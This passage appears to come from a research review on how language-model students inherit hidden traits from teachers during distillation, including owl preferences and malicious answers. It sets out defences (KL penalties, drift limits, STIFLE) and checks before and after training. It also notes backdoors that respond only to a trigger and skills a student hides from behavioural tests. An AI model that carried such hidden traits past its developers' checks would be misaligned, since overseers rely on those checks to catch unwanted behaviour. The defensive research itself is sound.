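Applying a penalty only during the first pass kept most of the gain in mathematics and almost none of the French. Applying it late kept less of the mathematics gain and more of the French than applying it early. In tests with animal preferences, stopping training early didn't prevent transfer. Freezing some of the model's layers reduced transfer only partly, and accuracy fell further as more layers were frozen.

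The penalty requires an extra pass through the base model at every step, and it can't remove anything the base model already does. Yanagisawa and colleagues failed to pass on misalignment reliably, so they couldn't test whether the penalty prevents it. Liu and colleagues tested a KL penalty on malicious behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B. It cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 9.9% and lowered accuracy on the number lists by 8.8 points. A stronger penalty cut malicious answers to 3.6% and lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. Because accuracy was measured only on the number lists, the loss may matter little for useful skills.

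### Limiting drift along a known trait

Liu and colleagues' own method penalises only the change that matters. It rests on a measure of how strongly a trait prompt $s$ favours a response $r$ to a prompt $x$, compared with $K$ neutral prompts $s_k$:

$$G(x,r) = \log p(r \mid s, x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(r \mid s_k, x)$$

When a teacher writes under the trait prompt, the average of $G$ over its responses equals the average KL divergence between its outputs with the trait prompt and with each neutral one. KL divergence can't be negative, so the teacher's data favors the trait on average, even if many individual responses favor the neutral prompts. This tendency is hard to see in single examples. The correlation between a list's score and the student's movement after one step on that list was only 0.05 to 0.27. Across groups of lists, after 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85.

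The method therefore watches the accumulated movement, in four steps:

1. The developer writes system prompts with and without the trait, and questions whose possible answers either express it or don't.
2. The base model scores every answer under every system prompt. The difference between the trait prompts and the neutral ones gives a fixed list of weights, $w$, for the answers.
3. Every five training steps, the student scores the same answers without a trait prompt. If $\ell$ is its list of scores and $\ell_0$ the base model's, the drift is $c = w^\top(\ell - \ell_0)$.
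4. The loss gains a penalty if the drift leaves a narrow range around zero:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\Big[\max(0,\,c-h)^2 + \max(0,\,-h-c)^2\Big]$$

The width $h$ comes from how much the base model's scores vary between questions. The table gives the main results.

| Model and trait | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the limit | Change in number-list accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
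| Qwen2.5-7B, owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, owls | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% | −4.3 |

The limit barely reduced Qwen's accuracy, but it had a larger effect on Llama's. It lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.5 to 4.2 points even for the other four animal preferences, which barely transferred under ordinary fine-tuning.

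The limit may not have to follow the trait so precisely. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning gave an owl rate of 15.4%, and the limit reduced it to 2.0%. Using weights built from shuffled animal labels reduced it to 2.6%, while using a random direction at right angles to the owl direction left it at 13.0%. Limiting movement on animal questions in general may be enough for an animal preference.

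The method also worked on two traits at once, cutting an owl preference from 21.3% to 1.7% and malicious answers from 43.1% to zero in the same student. But the developers had listed both traits in advance. Liu and colleagues warn that a student might acquire an unlisted trait, or acquire a listed one in another way during longer training.

### STIFLE

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find a trait without being told what it is. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a teacher's trait affects all its data in much the same way, while the skills in the data vary from task to task:

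1. The teacher writes datasets for $m$ different tasks.
2. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each one and records the change in its weights, $\Delta_j$.
3. The program calculates the average change $\bar\Delta$ and a matrix $S$ that describes how the changes vary around it.
4. It estimates the trait's direction as

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

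Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions with low variance. Suppose the trait contributes 1 to the average change with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes 10 with a variance of 25. The plain average points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each contribution by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.4 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

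Egan and colleagues define a direction's inconsistency $\rho$ as its variance divided by its squared mean. They prove that the share of the estimate pointing away from the trait is at most about $(\rho_{\text{trait}}/\rho_{\text{skill}})^2$. The proof assumes that the trait is far more consistent than any shared skill, that the trait's strength doesn't rise and fall with those skills, and that the remaining differences between tasks cancel out on average.

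They tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, lists of minerals, code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine students and subtracted a multiple of it from the tenth:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,(\hat u^\top \Delta)\,\hat u$$

For each task, some value of $\alpha$ up to 1 removed the preference without harming performance. Performance was not measured on code, and for the six list-writing tasks it meant only producing a list in the right format.

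Choosing $\alpha$ requires a test for the trait, so the developer must first work out what the direction represents. Egan and colleagues do this by exaggerating the edit. With $\alpha$ between about 5 and 8, the student brought up its animal even when asked for the capital of France. This helps identify the trait, but the theory doesn't fully explain it, because any $\alpha$ above 1 pushes the student past zero and away from the trait, which might be expected to make it avoid the animal.

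STIFLE also requires a separate fine-tuned student for each task, while ordinary distillation needs only one student. The experiments on STIFLE, KL penalties and drift limits all trained adapters on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the three methods has been shown to work in full fine-tuning or in a very large model.

### Several natural traits

In all these experiments, the researchers planted a trait with a prompt they wrote. An ordinary teacher has many tendencies at once, including its tone, its caution and how it describes its own identity. STIFLE always returns a single direction, so if several tendencies are consistent, that direction mixes them.

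For example, suppose a teacher adds two independent traits in perpendicular directions, with average strengths of 1 and 3 and standard deviations proportional to those strengths. Dividing each mean by its variance gives the weaker trait three times the weight of the stronger one. Removing the average update's component along the resulting direction leaves the stronger trait at 2.4, or 80% of its original strength, and changes the weaker one from 1 to −0.8. A developer who tested only for the weaker trait might conclude that the edit had worked.

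Natural traits may also break the assumption of consistency. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that varies greatly between datasets is less dangerous because students won't inherit it reliably. Gemini's confusion about dates may be a counterexample. Prompts involving dates had far more influence on it than other prompts did, so its strength would probably vary between tasks, yet students acquired it readily. A backdoor that responds only to a trigger would be even harder to find this way, and Egan and colleagues leave such conditional traits to future work.

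Knowing the trait doesn't fully solve the problem, because related traits interact. A limit designed around the teacher's trait might miss the gain in a similar trait, which Zhao and Zhong often found to be larger. They also gave teachers two favourite colours at once. When the two preferences shifted the teacher's activations in opposing directions, one colour ended above the control and the other below it in 58% of pairs, compared with 22% when the shifts were similar. This makes the effect of a combination hard to predict from tests of each trait alone.

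### Checks before distillation

Testing the teacher for unwanted behaviour finds only what the tester thinks to look for. A developer may also want to know how much of a trait will pass on. Madl points out that a score meant to predict this can correlate with transfer in one set of experiments without measuring anything that transfer depends on. To be useful in practice, the score also needs a fixed threshold with a known rate of missed cases. None of the scores Madl tried met these requirements for language models. Checking the training targets for a forbidden word isn't enough either, because related words can carry the preference, as they did for "seven".

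If the developer can describe the trait in a prompt, Liu and colleagues' score $G$ can rank the data. They divided number lists into six equal groups by score and trained one Qwen student on each. The students trained on the two highest-scoring groups gave malicious answers 36% and 41% of the time, while the student trained on the lowest-scoring group gave none. With Llama, the rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.1% and did not clearly follow the scores. The scores also predicted transfer between model families poorly. Five of the six sets of owl lists from unrelated teachers had a higher average score than the lists from the student's own model, but passed on less of the preference.

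### Checks after distillation

Testing the student directly avoids having to predict transfer, but the result depends on what the student is compared with. A control student trained on neutral data is a better reference than the base model, because neutral data can shift preferences too. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that initially strong preferences shifted the most.

The measured preference also depends on how the question is worded. Students trained on reasoning traces showed little preference for the teacher's animal when Egan and colleagues asked about it in the usual way, but a stronger preference when the researchers asked for reasoning in the same format as the training data.

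Some checks use the model's internals. Madl's tool distill-lint automates the scan for tokens with unusually high probabilities, using only the student and its base model. If a token's probability rose because its vector overlaps with those of related tokens, the tool can edit the output layer to remove the increase. A clean result is no evidence about whether the student has traits such as sycophancy. If a check finds a problem, preference training may reduce it, but in *Imprinting* part of the inherited difference remained afterward.

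Behavioural tests can also miss a skill that a student still has but has learned not to show. Lee and colleagues' original model matched the oracle almost perfectly, yet it relearned Korean within a few hundred steps. A developer can look for such a skill by fine-tuning a copy of the student on the unwanted material and comparing its learning speed with that of a model that never had the skill. The test has to cover several kinds of fine-tuning, since methods that withstood some kinds failed against others.
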